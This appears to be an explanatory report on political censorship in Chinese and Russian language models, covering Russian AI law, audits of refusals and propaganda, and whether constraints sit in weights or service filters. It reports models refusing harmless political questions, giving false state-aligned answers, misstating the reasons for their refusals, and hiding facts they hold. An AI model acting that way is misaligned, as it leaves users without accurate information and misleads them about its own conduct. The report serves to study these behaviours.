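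The reference answers matter more than the list of values, which is too general to settle most questions. A 2022 presidential decree names patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, collectivism and historical memory, but also dignity, mercy and human rights. A woman deciding whether to turn down a job abroad to look after her father could use it to support either choice. If the reference answers always favor duty to family, the institute will be testing for a narrower set of values than the decree contains.

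BFM.ru reported in August that the test would be voluntary and that passing it would make state support and public contracts available. Developers of sovereign and national models may also train on publicly available copyrighted works without infringing copyright. The law doesn't prohibit foreign models or unlabeled Russian ones (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*).

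The pressure could grow from March 2027, when the government can start reserving certain uses for models with a label. The bill's explanatory note focuses mainly on state information systems, but the government could also add banks or hospitals. Systems whose models were built or in use by 1 March 2027 have until September 2032 to switch, provided they keep their data in Russia. A bank could therefore put Qwen into a new service in early 2027 and run it for five years before any such rule applied.

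### Older speech laws and unasked refusals

Russian chatbots were refusing political questions well before the new law, and companies had other legal reasons to be careful. Since March 2022, anyone who publicly spreads what the authorities consider knowingly false information about the armed forces can go to prison for up to 15 years. "Discrediting" the army brings a fine the first time and a criminal charge if repeated. A December 2022 law bans "propaganda" of same-sex relationships to people of any age, and older laws punish extremism, justifying terrorism and denying Nazi crimes.

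Lawmakers wrote these rules for people and publishers, and it isn't clear how they apply when software writes a reply that only one user sees. A prosecutor would also have trouble showing that a language model *knew* a statement was false. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that content rules already bound developers but that AI largely fell outside the framework. Companies still have good reason to avoid becoming the test case, because all four leading developers (Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS) depend on state licenses, contracts and goodwill.

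Some refusals by Russian models go well beyond what Russian law requires. Anna Ryzhova, a researcher at the University of Passau, told Meduza that GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI decline even innocent questions about Putin, including whether he is a good leader. No Russian law forbids a company to praise the president. A blanket refusal is easier than teaching a model to tell safe questions from dangerous ones, and it also covers users who follow a harmless question with a harder one.

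Some officials object even when national models avoid sensitive questions. *Sovereign Intelligence*, a 2026 article from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, reports that GigaChat and YandexGPT evade questions about the status of Crimea and the killings in Bucha. It also reports that former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of Russia's Human Rights Council accused Russian models of liberal bias and a lack of patriotism. Nationalists complained that the models wouldn't state plainly that the occupied regions belong to Russia.

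The article also claims that this pressure forces companies to keep adjusting their models' weights and that the new law programs AI to reject facts that contradict state policy. It offers no evidence about the adjustments, and its description of the law is premature. The values test is voluntary and hasn't started, so the test and its reference answers can't explain the evasions that users already see. Once the test starts, developers who want a label will have to replace refusals with approved statements if the institute penalizes evasive answers, much as the Chinese limit on refusals encourages companies to do, but the present refusals will pass if it penalizes only wrong answers.

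### Belarus and the United States

Russia and Belarus also plan to build a "patriotic AI" together. The project doesn't regulate what other models may answer, so it places no duty on Sber or Yandex. If the developers start from open Chinese weights, as several Russian companies have, some of the model's refusals and opinions may come from the Chinese model.

The United States has used government purchasing to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should keep out of a model's answers. As with the Russian test, companies can still sell other models to private customers, but a company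 that wants government contracts has a reason to change its model for everyone, because maintaining two versions costs more than one.

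## Audits of how national models answer political questions

Chinese chatbots refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than American chatbots do, and Russian chatbots refuse most often when asked about Russia. Researchers found this through audits, in which they ask many models the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers can audit a model without access to the company's training data, but an audit shows only how the finished model behaves, not which developer or law is responsible.

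### Chinese models on Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2 and three GPT models). They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They repeated the set in 100 separate conversations with each model except Ernie Bot, for which they had fewer.

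When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also generally wrote shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals, so they may also have left information out of the answers they did give.

The results for accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate was about 22 percent, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10 percent. Some of the errors look like deliberate evasion. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and praised the government for keeping the internet clean. Another described Liu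 Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The error about Liu could also have come from a weak model trained on little text about him, without any censorship.

Chinese models might also refuse more because they are less capable, or because their developers make them cautious about everything. To check, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions out of the 145, on subjects the Chinese government publicizes or lets people discuss. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so general weakness or caution can't explain most of the gap on the more sensitive questions. The models refused somewhat less often when asked in English than in Chinese, but language mattered much less than the country the model came from.

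Neither check fully rules out the influence of training text. Censors have deleted much of what people wrote on the Chinese internet about protests and dissidents. A model trained mostly on Chinese text could therefore have the least information about the most sensitive subjects, whatever language the user writes in. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so they would have counted some answers caused by missing information as refusals.

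The pattern persists in newer DeepSeek models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests involving harmless political claims and on requests involving criticism of China of the kind found in mainstream Western news and human rights reports. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the requests involving harmless claims and 18 percent of those involving criticism of China. Compliance dropped by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China. CTGT used V4 Flash as a teacher, so its student did not inherit constraints that were strong in the teacher.

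*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects and, as a control, 100 about American politics. R1 differed significantly from the other models only on the Chinese subjects. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not differ significantly on either set, which suggests that results can depend on how a tester accesses the model.

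### Russian chatbots

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) at Ghent University compared Chinese, Russian and Western models in one audit, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They reused descriptions of political figures collected by Buyl and colleagues, and kept 156,486 replies from 14 models about 2,371 people, including politicians, diplomats, soldiers and activists, in the six official UN languages.

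Noels and colleagues divided hard censorship into three types because the form of a refusal hints at its source. An error message, or the same reply to many different questions, suggests a service filter, while a refusal worded differently each time more likely comes from the model's training.

Refusals made up only 3.3 percent of all replies, but Yandex's YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat refused very often in Russian. Both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both used stock replies. When the prompt concerned Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT replied in Russian that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page. DeepSeek and Qwen likewise refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini showed a similar pattern with its default safety filters on, refusing most often when asked about people from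 the United States and other developed countries.

To measure soft censorship, Noels and colleagues had another model check each description against a list of crimes, human rights and development goals and record whether it credited or blamed the person on each item. They counted an omission when a model's description left out a point that at least 80 percent of the models made about that person. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude tended to omit the most. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out about them, which is consistent with Baidu trying to stay under China's limit on refusals. All three models also write shorter answers on average, which may explain some of the omissions.

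The 80 percent rule can also miss the omissions that matter most for China. If the three Chinese models all left out the same accusation against a Chinese politician and the other 11 models included it, only 79 percent of the models would have mentioned it, and the method would record no omission. Noels and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that a mostly Western panel exaggerates omissions by non-Western models. Both errors are possible. The sample is also small, since in English the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China.

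In a smaller test in January 2025, journalists at Holod, an independent Russian outlet, questioned DeepSeek and YandexGPT. Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025) added GigaChat to the comparison. GigaChat wouldn't discuss what happened on 24 February 2022, how the opposition leader Alexey Navalny died, or what kind of political regime Russia has. YandexGPT pointed users to search results when they asked about Navalny's death or who started the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek answered questions on all these subjects in Russian and described Russia's political system as authoritarian or hybrid.

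GigaChat was also cautious about China. It first declined to describe the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989. It described them when Meduza asked about the photograph of a man facing a line of tanks, but then declined to give the number of deaths. DeepSeek described the killings openly in Russian but refused to discuss them in Chinese, English and three other languages. On Taiwan, DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position, while GigaChat called the island's status disputed. Meduza calls the test "by no means scientific". Still, Sber trains GigaChat's weights from scratch, so a Russian chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen hasn't necessarily inherited the refusal from Chinese weights.

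A year later, another audit found that Yandex's Alice assistant repeated Kremlin claims in Russian instead of avoiding the subject. Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Its founder, Samokhodskyi, reports in *I tested Russia's AI* that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers, including the false claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. In English, it refused 86 percent of the questions.

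Samokhodskyi asked seven questions in each language, so 86 percent means six out of seven answers. With many more questions of the same kind, Alice's rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 42 percent to nearly 100 percent. The contrast between Russian and English is too large to dismiss, but the audit can't show how Alice usually answers political questions. It also doesn't show that Yandex changed its approach after Holod's test, since Holod asked different questions and may have tested a different Yandex product.

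DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion. The four American chatbots endorsed no propaganda in any language. Samokhodskyi criticizes them for treating the cause of the war as a matter of perspective, but this criticism concerns balance more than censorship.

### Russian state narratives in other countries' models

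In 2026 the government-sponsored Institute of the Estonian Language released a larger test of the same problem, a benchmark of 75 questions on 14 Russian narratives, such as justifications for the war in Ukraine and for the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Some questions are neutral, some contain a false premise, and some are open attempts to extract disinformation. The institute tested 60 models in English, Estonian and Russian, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers from 1 (repeats Russian talking points) to 5, and experts from Propastop, a volunteer counter-propaganda group, checked its grading.

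Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 95.2 out of 100. Alibaba's Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Plus was also near the top, while the French company Mistral's models were in the bottom third. Two other American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 88.9 and 73. The developer's country is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles Russian claims. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash did noticeably worse in Russian than in English, while language mattered less for some other models.

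Claude models did best in the test, but a Claude model graded it and may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. If so, Qwen 3.6 could benefit too, since Anthropic accuses Alibaba of training it on Claude's answers. Qwen may instead have learned from Claude how to reject a false premise, or Alibaba may have trained it to do so independently. Neither The Decoder nor Ars Technica mentions a Russian model among the results, so the published rankings don't help compare Alice or GigaChat with foreign models.

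### American models that won't criticize foreign rulers

American models also refuse some political requests about China, which makes it harder to trace a refusal to a Chinese source. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board's researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems criticizing leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent the prompts in English from Australia and switched off the cloud platforms' content filters.

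On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
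| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused roughly 45 percent of requests about permissive places and 66 percent of those about restrictive ones. These two models raised both averages considerably, but the gap between the two groups of countries doesn't depend on them, because five of the eight models in the table also show it.

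Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five for one criticizing Donald Trump. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't create such a flyer about Xi or any other political leader, even though it did so for Trump. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Local law can't fully explain the refusals, because the models also often refused requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal rates for Taiwan.

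Given these results, a Chinese developer that trained a model on a broad set of Claude Sonnet 4's answers could have taught it to avoid criticizing Xi, even though Claude is an American model. A tester who found this behavior in the finished model would probably blame Chinese censorship.

DeepSeek differed more clearly from most of the other models on questions about opinions. When asked whether there were good reasons to protest against Chinese authorities, both DeepSeek models always answered no. R1 did not defer to governments in general, since it gave favorable answers about Turkey's authorities only 2 percent of the time. But the answer about protest isn't unique to Chinese models, because Llama 4 Maverick also said there were no good reasons to protest against Xi.

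### Models built on Chinese weights

In the first half of 2025, 39 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Qwen, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. Any political constraints that survive fine-tuning could therefore reach many users who don't know their model is based on a Chinese one.

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) identified 19 public models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Some were officially registered as "domestic base models" in government-backed projects. The researchers put political questions to four of the 19, all built on Qwen, and to 17 Chinese models and four Llama models.

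The 300 questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written to help companies meet China's rules. They covered subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Ito and Takaguchi asked them in Chinese and searched the answers for phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or of reservation, such as "As an AI language model". On average, the Chinese models used such phrases in 40.7 percent of their answers, the Japanese ones in 11.7 percent and the Llama models in 5.8 percent. Individual models differed much more than these averages suggest:

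| Model | Answers with refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| Qwen 14B (China) | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (China) | 44.7% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B (United States) | 21.3% |
| Japanese model C | 11.0% |
| Japanese models A and B | 0% |
| Baichuan 7B (China) | 0% |

Model D probably kept much of its starting model's behavior, but Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four Japanese models, so nobody can calculate exactly how much. D's rate was a little over half that of its starting model if it started from Qwen 14B, and about four-fifths if it started from Qwen 2.5 32B.

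The questions make the refusals ambiguous. One asks how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to build support for Uyghur independence. A model might refuse because of the subject, or because it won't help spread disinformation on any subject. Llama 2 13B's refusal rate suggests that many of the questions trigger ordinary refusals of harmful requests, since that model had no Chinese censorship to inherit.

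The wording of some answers is better evidence of inheritance. Asked about Taiwan, model C replied that separatism violated the Chinese constitution and that Taiwan was "an inseparable part of China". Model D called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. A Japanese company would have little reason to train such replies into a product for Japanese customers, so they very likely came from Qwen. Neither reply, as Ito and Takaguchi quote it, contains any of the phrases they counted, so their percentages may miss some of the clearest cases.

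Models A and B show that a developer can remove most of these constraints. Ito and Takaguchi found the same reduction when they read the answers themselves. All four Japanese models had gone through continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain why two kept Chinese positions and two apparently didn't. The companies may have fine-tuned their models differently or started from different versions of Qwen. The test also didn't include questions in Japanese, the language most of these models' users would write in.

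An informal 2024 test by a developer named Leonard, summarized in a blog post (Willison, 2024), also found that fine-tuning can remove the constraints. Some of the Dolphin models, which are fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2, showed no significant Chinese constraints. The original Qwen 2 refused over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English on the same questions, but sometimes gave nationalist propaganda instead. Pan and Xu, by contrast, found more refusals in Chinese than in English.

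We found no comparable English-language audit of the Russian and South Korean models built on Qwen, though one may exist in Russian or Korean. The Ghent audit covered YandexGPT 4 Lite, not YandexGPT 5 Pro, which Yandex built from Qwen's weights. We also found no test of Rakuten AI 3.0, a large Japanese model from March 2026 that King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) describes as a rebranded DeepSeek V3.

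Testers who want to fill these gaps should control the setup they use to run the models, since differences in setup probably explain the conflicting results on DeepSeek's Llama model. They should also ask a Russian model built on Qwen about both Russia and China. Refusals to answer questions about Bucha would suggest that the behavior came from the Russian developer, while Chinese official phrases about Taiwan would suggest that it came from Qwen.

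### Why the audits can't identify the cause

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese regulation explains much of the gap they found, but they say their study doesn't prove it. They tested each model at only one point in time, and the companies that made the models differ in many ways besides the laws they must follow. The best evidence for their explanation is that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before China's rules took effect in August 2023, refused least. But this is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

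The results for Baichuan show how much the model version can matter. Pan and Xu recorded a refusal rate of 60 percent, the highest in their study, while Ito and Takaguchi found rates between 0 and 35 percent for four Baichuan models. The two studies used different questions and different models, and probably accessed the models differently. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, where a company can add service filters, while Ito and Takaguchi tested models with public weights.

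Training text is a competing explanation, since it can slant a model's answers even when no censorship law applies to the developer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes research in *Nature* that found text from Chinese state media in a public training dataset. Several GPT and Claude models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from such text. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models the same political questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 84 percent of the time, and Claude Opus's was 88 percent of the time. In a related test covering 37 countries, the models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favorably in the local language than in English.

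Yet GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. State media in the training data can apparently make a model's answers friendlier to Beijing without making it refuse, so the high refusal rates of Chinese models probably have another cause, such as deliberate training or filtering. Soft censorship, such as playing down a protest, is harder to attribute, because a national model and its starting model may both have learned it from the same news articles.

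## Whether censorship sits in the model or in the service around it

A user who asks a chatbot about Tiananmen Square and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model generated the refusal or a service filter blocked its answer. The distinction matters much more to a developer in another country, who can download the model's weights but not the filter.

When a company has published its weights, a tester can ask the same questions through the company's public service and on a downloaded copy. Suppose the downloaded copy refuses a share $m$ of the questions, and the service blocks a share $f$ of the answers the model would otherwise have given. The share that users see refused is then

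$$s = m + (1-m)f$$

If the downloaded copy refuses 20 percent of the questions and the service refuses 60 percent, the service blocks half of the answers the model would otherwise give ($f = 0.5$). The calculation works only if both tests use the same version of the model with the same settings. It also counts only refusals, so it misses any slant in the answers that get through.

### Where a constraint can enter

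A political constraint can enter through the pretraining text, later training, a system prompt or a filter. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the service places before the user's message in every conversation.

| Where the constraint enters | Typical trace | Comes with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Facts are missing or slanted even in the base version, often more in one language than another | Yes |
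| Fine-tuning and preference training | The finished model refuses or slants answers that the base version gives more openly | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | The constraint disappears when someone runs the model without the instructions | No |
| Service filter | An error code, or an answer that appears and then vanishes | No |

An answer that disappears is the clearest of these traces. A language model can't delete text that has already reached the screen, so other software must have removed it. Fortune (2025) saw this in DeepSeek's app, which began displaying information about the Tiananmen massacre, then replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Questions about the Uyghurs had the same result.

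Error codes are nearly as clear. Alibaba's platform can return the code "data_inspection_failed" instead of an answer from Qwen. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with peaceful political activities and counted such codes as refusals. Some requests differed only in the cities and government they named. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign democracy or an invented place.

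This is good evidence of a constraint aimed at Chinese politics, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether it is in the weights or the service. They add that the gap also appears among open-weight models, but they tested only two of these, and only one, a small Qwen model, was Chinese.

Repeated wording is harder to interpret. The Ghent audit treated identical replies to different questions as a sign of a filter, but Naseh and colleagues got R1's stock statements from downloaded weights, so fine-tuning can evidently produce them too.

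*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a subtler sign of suppression, a mismatch between R1's written reasoning and its final answer. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write an answer from R1's reasoning and flagged cases where R1's actual answer differed in meaning. A mismatch can show that information was lost between the reasoning and the answer, but not what caused the loss. Training could have taught R1 to omit from its answer what it had just written in its reasoning, and V3 may have constraints of its own.

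### Russian services and the GigaChat weights

Most of the evidence of heavy blocking in Russia comes from public services. The Ghent audit found that YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat refused very often in Russian. *Censored AI*, an article by the Lithuanian civil resistance group Respublica, gives YandexGPT's refusal rate in that audit as 27 percent.

The avoidance began earlier. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that Yandex's Alice and VKontakte's Marusia wouldn't answer questions about the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk or about the killings in Bucha.

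Sber's service can return the status "blacklist" instead of a finished answer, which suggests a filter outside the model, although that filter may deal mainly with profanity. To find out how much GigaChat avoids without the service, one person ran the downloaded weights of the GigaChat 3 preview. Claude wrote 21 questions on subjects sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine, and the tester asked the model these questions in English and Russian. For comparison, the tester asked Alibaba's Qwen3 similar questions about China and gave both sets to GPT-4o. Claude graded the answers.

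| Model and subject | In English | In Russian or Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 preview, Russia | 2 refusals | 3 refusals, 3 slanted |
| GPT-4o, Russia | 1 slanted | 3 slanted |
| Qwen3 235B, China | 1 refusal, 19 slanted | 2 refusals, 19 slanted |
| GPT-4o, China | 4 slanted | 9 slanted |

In Russian, GigaChat gave slanted answers no more often than GPT-4o. It refused a few questions that GPT-4o answered, but most of its replies were neither refusals nor slanted answers. If the public GigaChat blocks far more than this, Sber probably does much of the blocking outside the model.

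The test is too weak to show whether the censorship is in the model or in the service around it. One person ran it, and a model both wrote the questions and graded the answers, with no human check. Three refusals in 21 questions are consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 3 to 36 percent. The tester also didn't ask Sber's public service the same questions, and the audits of that service used different questions and earlier versions of GigaChat.

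The result also doesn't cover the later GigaChat 3.1. According to *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber added a full stage of preference training that the preview lacked. Sber says this stage was meant to improve quality and doesn't mention political subjects, but preference training is also a common way to teach refusals. Since Sber has published the 3.1 weights, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test on them and on the public service in the same week.

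The Qwen3 result is easier to trust. The difference between 19 slanted answers and 3 is too large to be chance, and only enormous grading errors could produce it. The tester reached Qwen3 through an American hosting company, which had no obvious reason to add a pro-Beijing slant, so the slant very likely came from the model's weights.

### Alice's vanishing answer

The best direct evidence of a filter in a Russian chatbot comes from Policy Genome's January 2026 audit, in which Yandex's Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in six of its seven answers in Russian. Respublica reports that two independent evaluators scored all 126 responses.

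During the study, Policy Genome's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi, asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. He describes a screen recording in which Alice correctly answered that Russian forces were responsible, and a few seconds later a refusal replaced the answer. According to Respublica, the refusal was a stock line saying that there are topics on which Alice might be mistaken and that it was better to stay silent on them.

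The model behind Alice could therefore produce an accurate English answer, which other software removed. That is firm evidence of a filter, but only for one question in one language. Alice refused six of the seven English questions, and the recording doesn't show whether the same filter caused the other refusals.

A filter that only blocks answers can't explain the Russian results. Alice refused none of the questions in Russian, and deleting text can't produce a false claim that Ukraine staged the massacre. That claim must have come from elsewhere, such as Alice's training, hidden instructions or web pages it looked up. Perhaps the filter let the Russian answers through because they already agreed with the official account. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that in Ukrainian, Alice mostly refused or repeated Kremlin claims.

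Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, calls the replaced answer "deliberate, real-time censorship". The description fits the recording, since such a filter has to be built deliberately. But Samokhodskyi also argues that Alice was trained to lie, which the recording doesn't show. The study's own method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, gives a more modest aim, "not to prove intent or infer causality".

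Respublica quotes Yandex's director for AI development, Alexander Krainov, as saying of such questions that "avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now" because a bad answer would probably get the company banned. This explains why Yandex avoids the questions, but not where it put the constraint. Respublica nevertheless claims that Yandex's leaders openly admit to embedding censorship in the neural network itself. That claim is also hard to reconcile with the article's own account of filters that intercept finished answers.

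Outsiders can't tell whether Alice's censorship sits in the model or in the service around it, because the base model Yandex published in September 2026 isn't the model behind the assistant. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between training and filtering as opaque in any model with closed weights.

Researchers can keep companies' filters out of their results by testing only models they can download, though this excludes Alice. The Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon took this approach for *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, putting 2,803 multiple-choice questions to 27 such models.

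### Constraints in Chinese weights

DeepSeek has built censorship into both its app and R1's weights. Alibaba seems to have relied more on its service to censor QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ censored very little when they ran it themselves but was much stricter on its official website.

However, they defined censorship as a refusal or a stock statement, so a model that gives fluent answers with an official slant counts as uncensored. Newer Qwen models increasingly answer this way. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests, and asked about some of these subjects in text alone. They counted calling a detention camp a "vocational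 training center" as state-aligned framing, even if the model answered at length.

Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell and state-aligned framing rose. Chinese models used such framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on which of two models judged the answers. The framing was most common, at 36.5 percent of answers, when the researchers asked about a subject by name without an image. Prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of it, even for the two models from outside China, so some of the framing probably comes from Chinese-language training text rather than deliberate constraints.

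The trend across the four Qwen models is suggestive, but they also differ in size, from 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest has a different architecture. If the trend is real, a tester who counts only refusals will conclude that newer Qwen weights are less censored than older ones, even though their answers have become more slanted.

Researchers have also looked for the constraint inside the network. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it labels "Chinese government alignment". To measure how the pattern affects answers, the researchers wrote 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and the origins of the coronavirus. Such a pattern comes from the model's weights, not a filter, though finding it doesn't show which stage of training created it.

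### What censored models still recognize

Gaps in the pretraining text could explain some of the false answers, but a March 2026 study found that this explanation fails for many questions. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about censored subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models often made false statements about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly.

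The researchers then asked the models to judge whether their own earlier answers were accurate. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, each Qwen model separated true answers from false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't have the Chinese constraints. So the models' weights contained information that contradicted what they had written. Later training had apparently taught them not to use it in their answers.

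The researchers could also elicit the missing facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model normally gave 26 percent of the facts. With their most effective method it gave 73 percent, although none of the material they used dealt with the censored subjects.

The result has limits. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether it had just said something inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. They also chose questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, which favors subjects where the model has the facts. On other subjects, the pretraining text may have left real gaps. Still, for the subjects tested, the result indicates that much of the constraint comes from fine-tuning or preference training.

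### How DeepSeek used Claude

DeepSeek may have used an American model to build some of these constraints. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude create "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted this material to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

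Anthropic inferred the purpose, since it could see the requests but not the training. It published no examples and doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of this kind. It also doesn't make clear whether Claude rewrote the sensitive questions or wrote safer answers to them.

If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used ordinary distillation for an unusual purpose. For example, it could give Claude a question about an imprisoned dissident and ask for a reply that a Chinese censor would accept. Claude would write a fluent reply whose politics followed DeepSeek's instructions. DeepSeek would then train its own model on the question and the reply.

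The student would therefore learn from Claude's text a political constraint that isn't Claude's own. Claude might answer the same question frankly if an ordinary user asked. A tester who compared the two models would find that they disagreed about the dissident and might wrongly conclude that Claude had no part in the student's answer.

A few such exchanges could be enough, as the experiment with R1's censored answers about Taiwan showed. Fluent alternatives would also suit Chinese rules that limit how often a chatbot may refuse. But Anthropic doesn't say when DeepSeek sent the requests, and R1 already had strong constraints in January 2025, so nobody can link Claude's text to a particular DeepSeek release.

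### Reusing the weights abroad

A filter affects only one provider's service, as Liu, Yu and colleagues point out, while a constraint in the weights is present in every copy of the model. T-Bank built its second Russian model from Qwen3-32B, one of the two Qwen3 models in the March 2026 study, so it began with weights that often give false answers about Chinese politics. Running the model on Russian computers, away from Alibaba's filters, would not have changed that. T-Bank's own training may have, but nobody has published a test.

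Later training can weaken or strengthen a model's censorship. Casademunt and colleagues found that training a censored Qwen model on ordinary chat examples, unrelated to China, made it more truthful. When they replaced the answers in the examples with DeepSeek's, the model became less truthful. A developer in Russia or Japan might therefore weaken Alibaba's censorship of Qwen without trying to, or strengthen it by training on a Chinese model's answers.

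Starting from uncensored weights also seems to reduce censorship. The researchers considered testing DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model but dropped it because it gave false answers much less often than R1. They suggest this may be because it was built from an uncensored Llama model. The lower rate of false answers fits better with the near-absence of censorship that Naseh and colleagues measured in that model than with the broad refusals that Rager and colleagues found.

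A developer can also deliberately remove constraints. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, independent groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers it used to suppress, which reduced its political refusals and preserved its reasoning. The weights often already contain the facts, which should make this easier, but the developer still has to find every slanted answer.

Distillation can turn a service filter into a trained constraint. If a developer collects answers through a service that replaces some of them with a stock refusal, the refusals enter the training data and the student model may learn to produce them. Developers can avoid this by running the teacher's weights locally, but if they are copying a closed model such as Alice, they can only try to find and delete the filtered replies.

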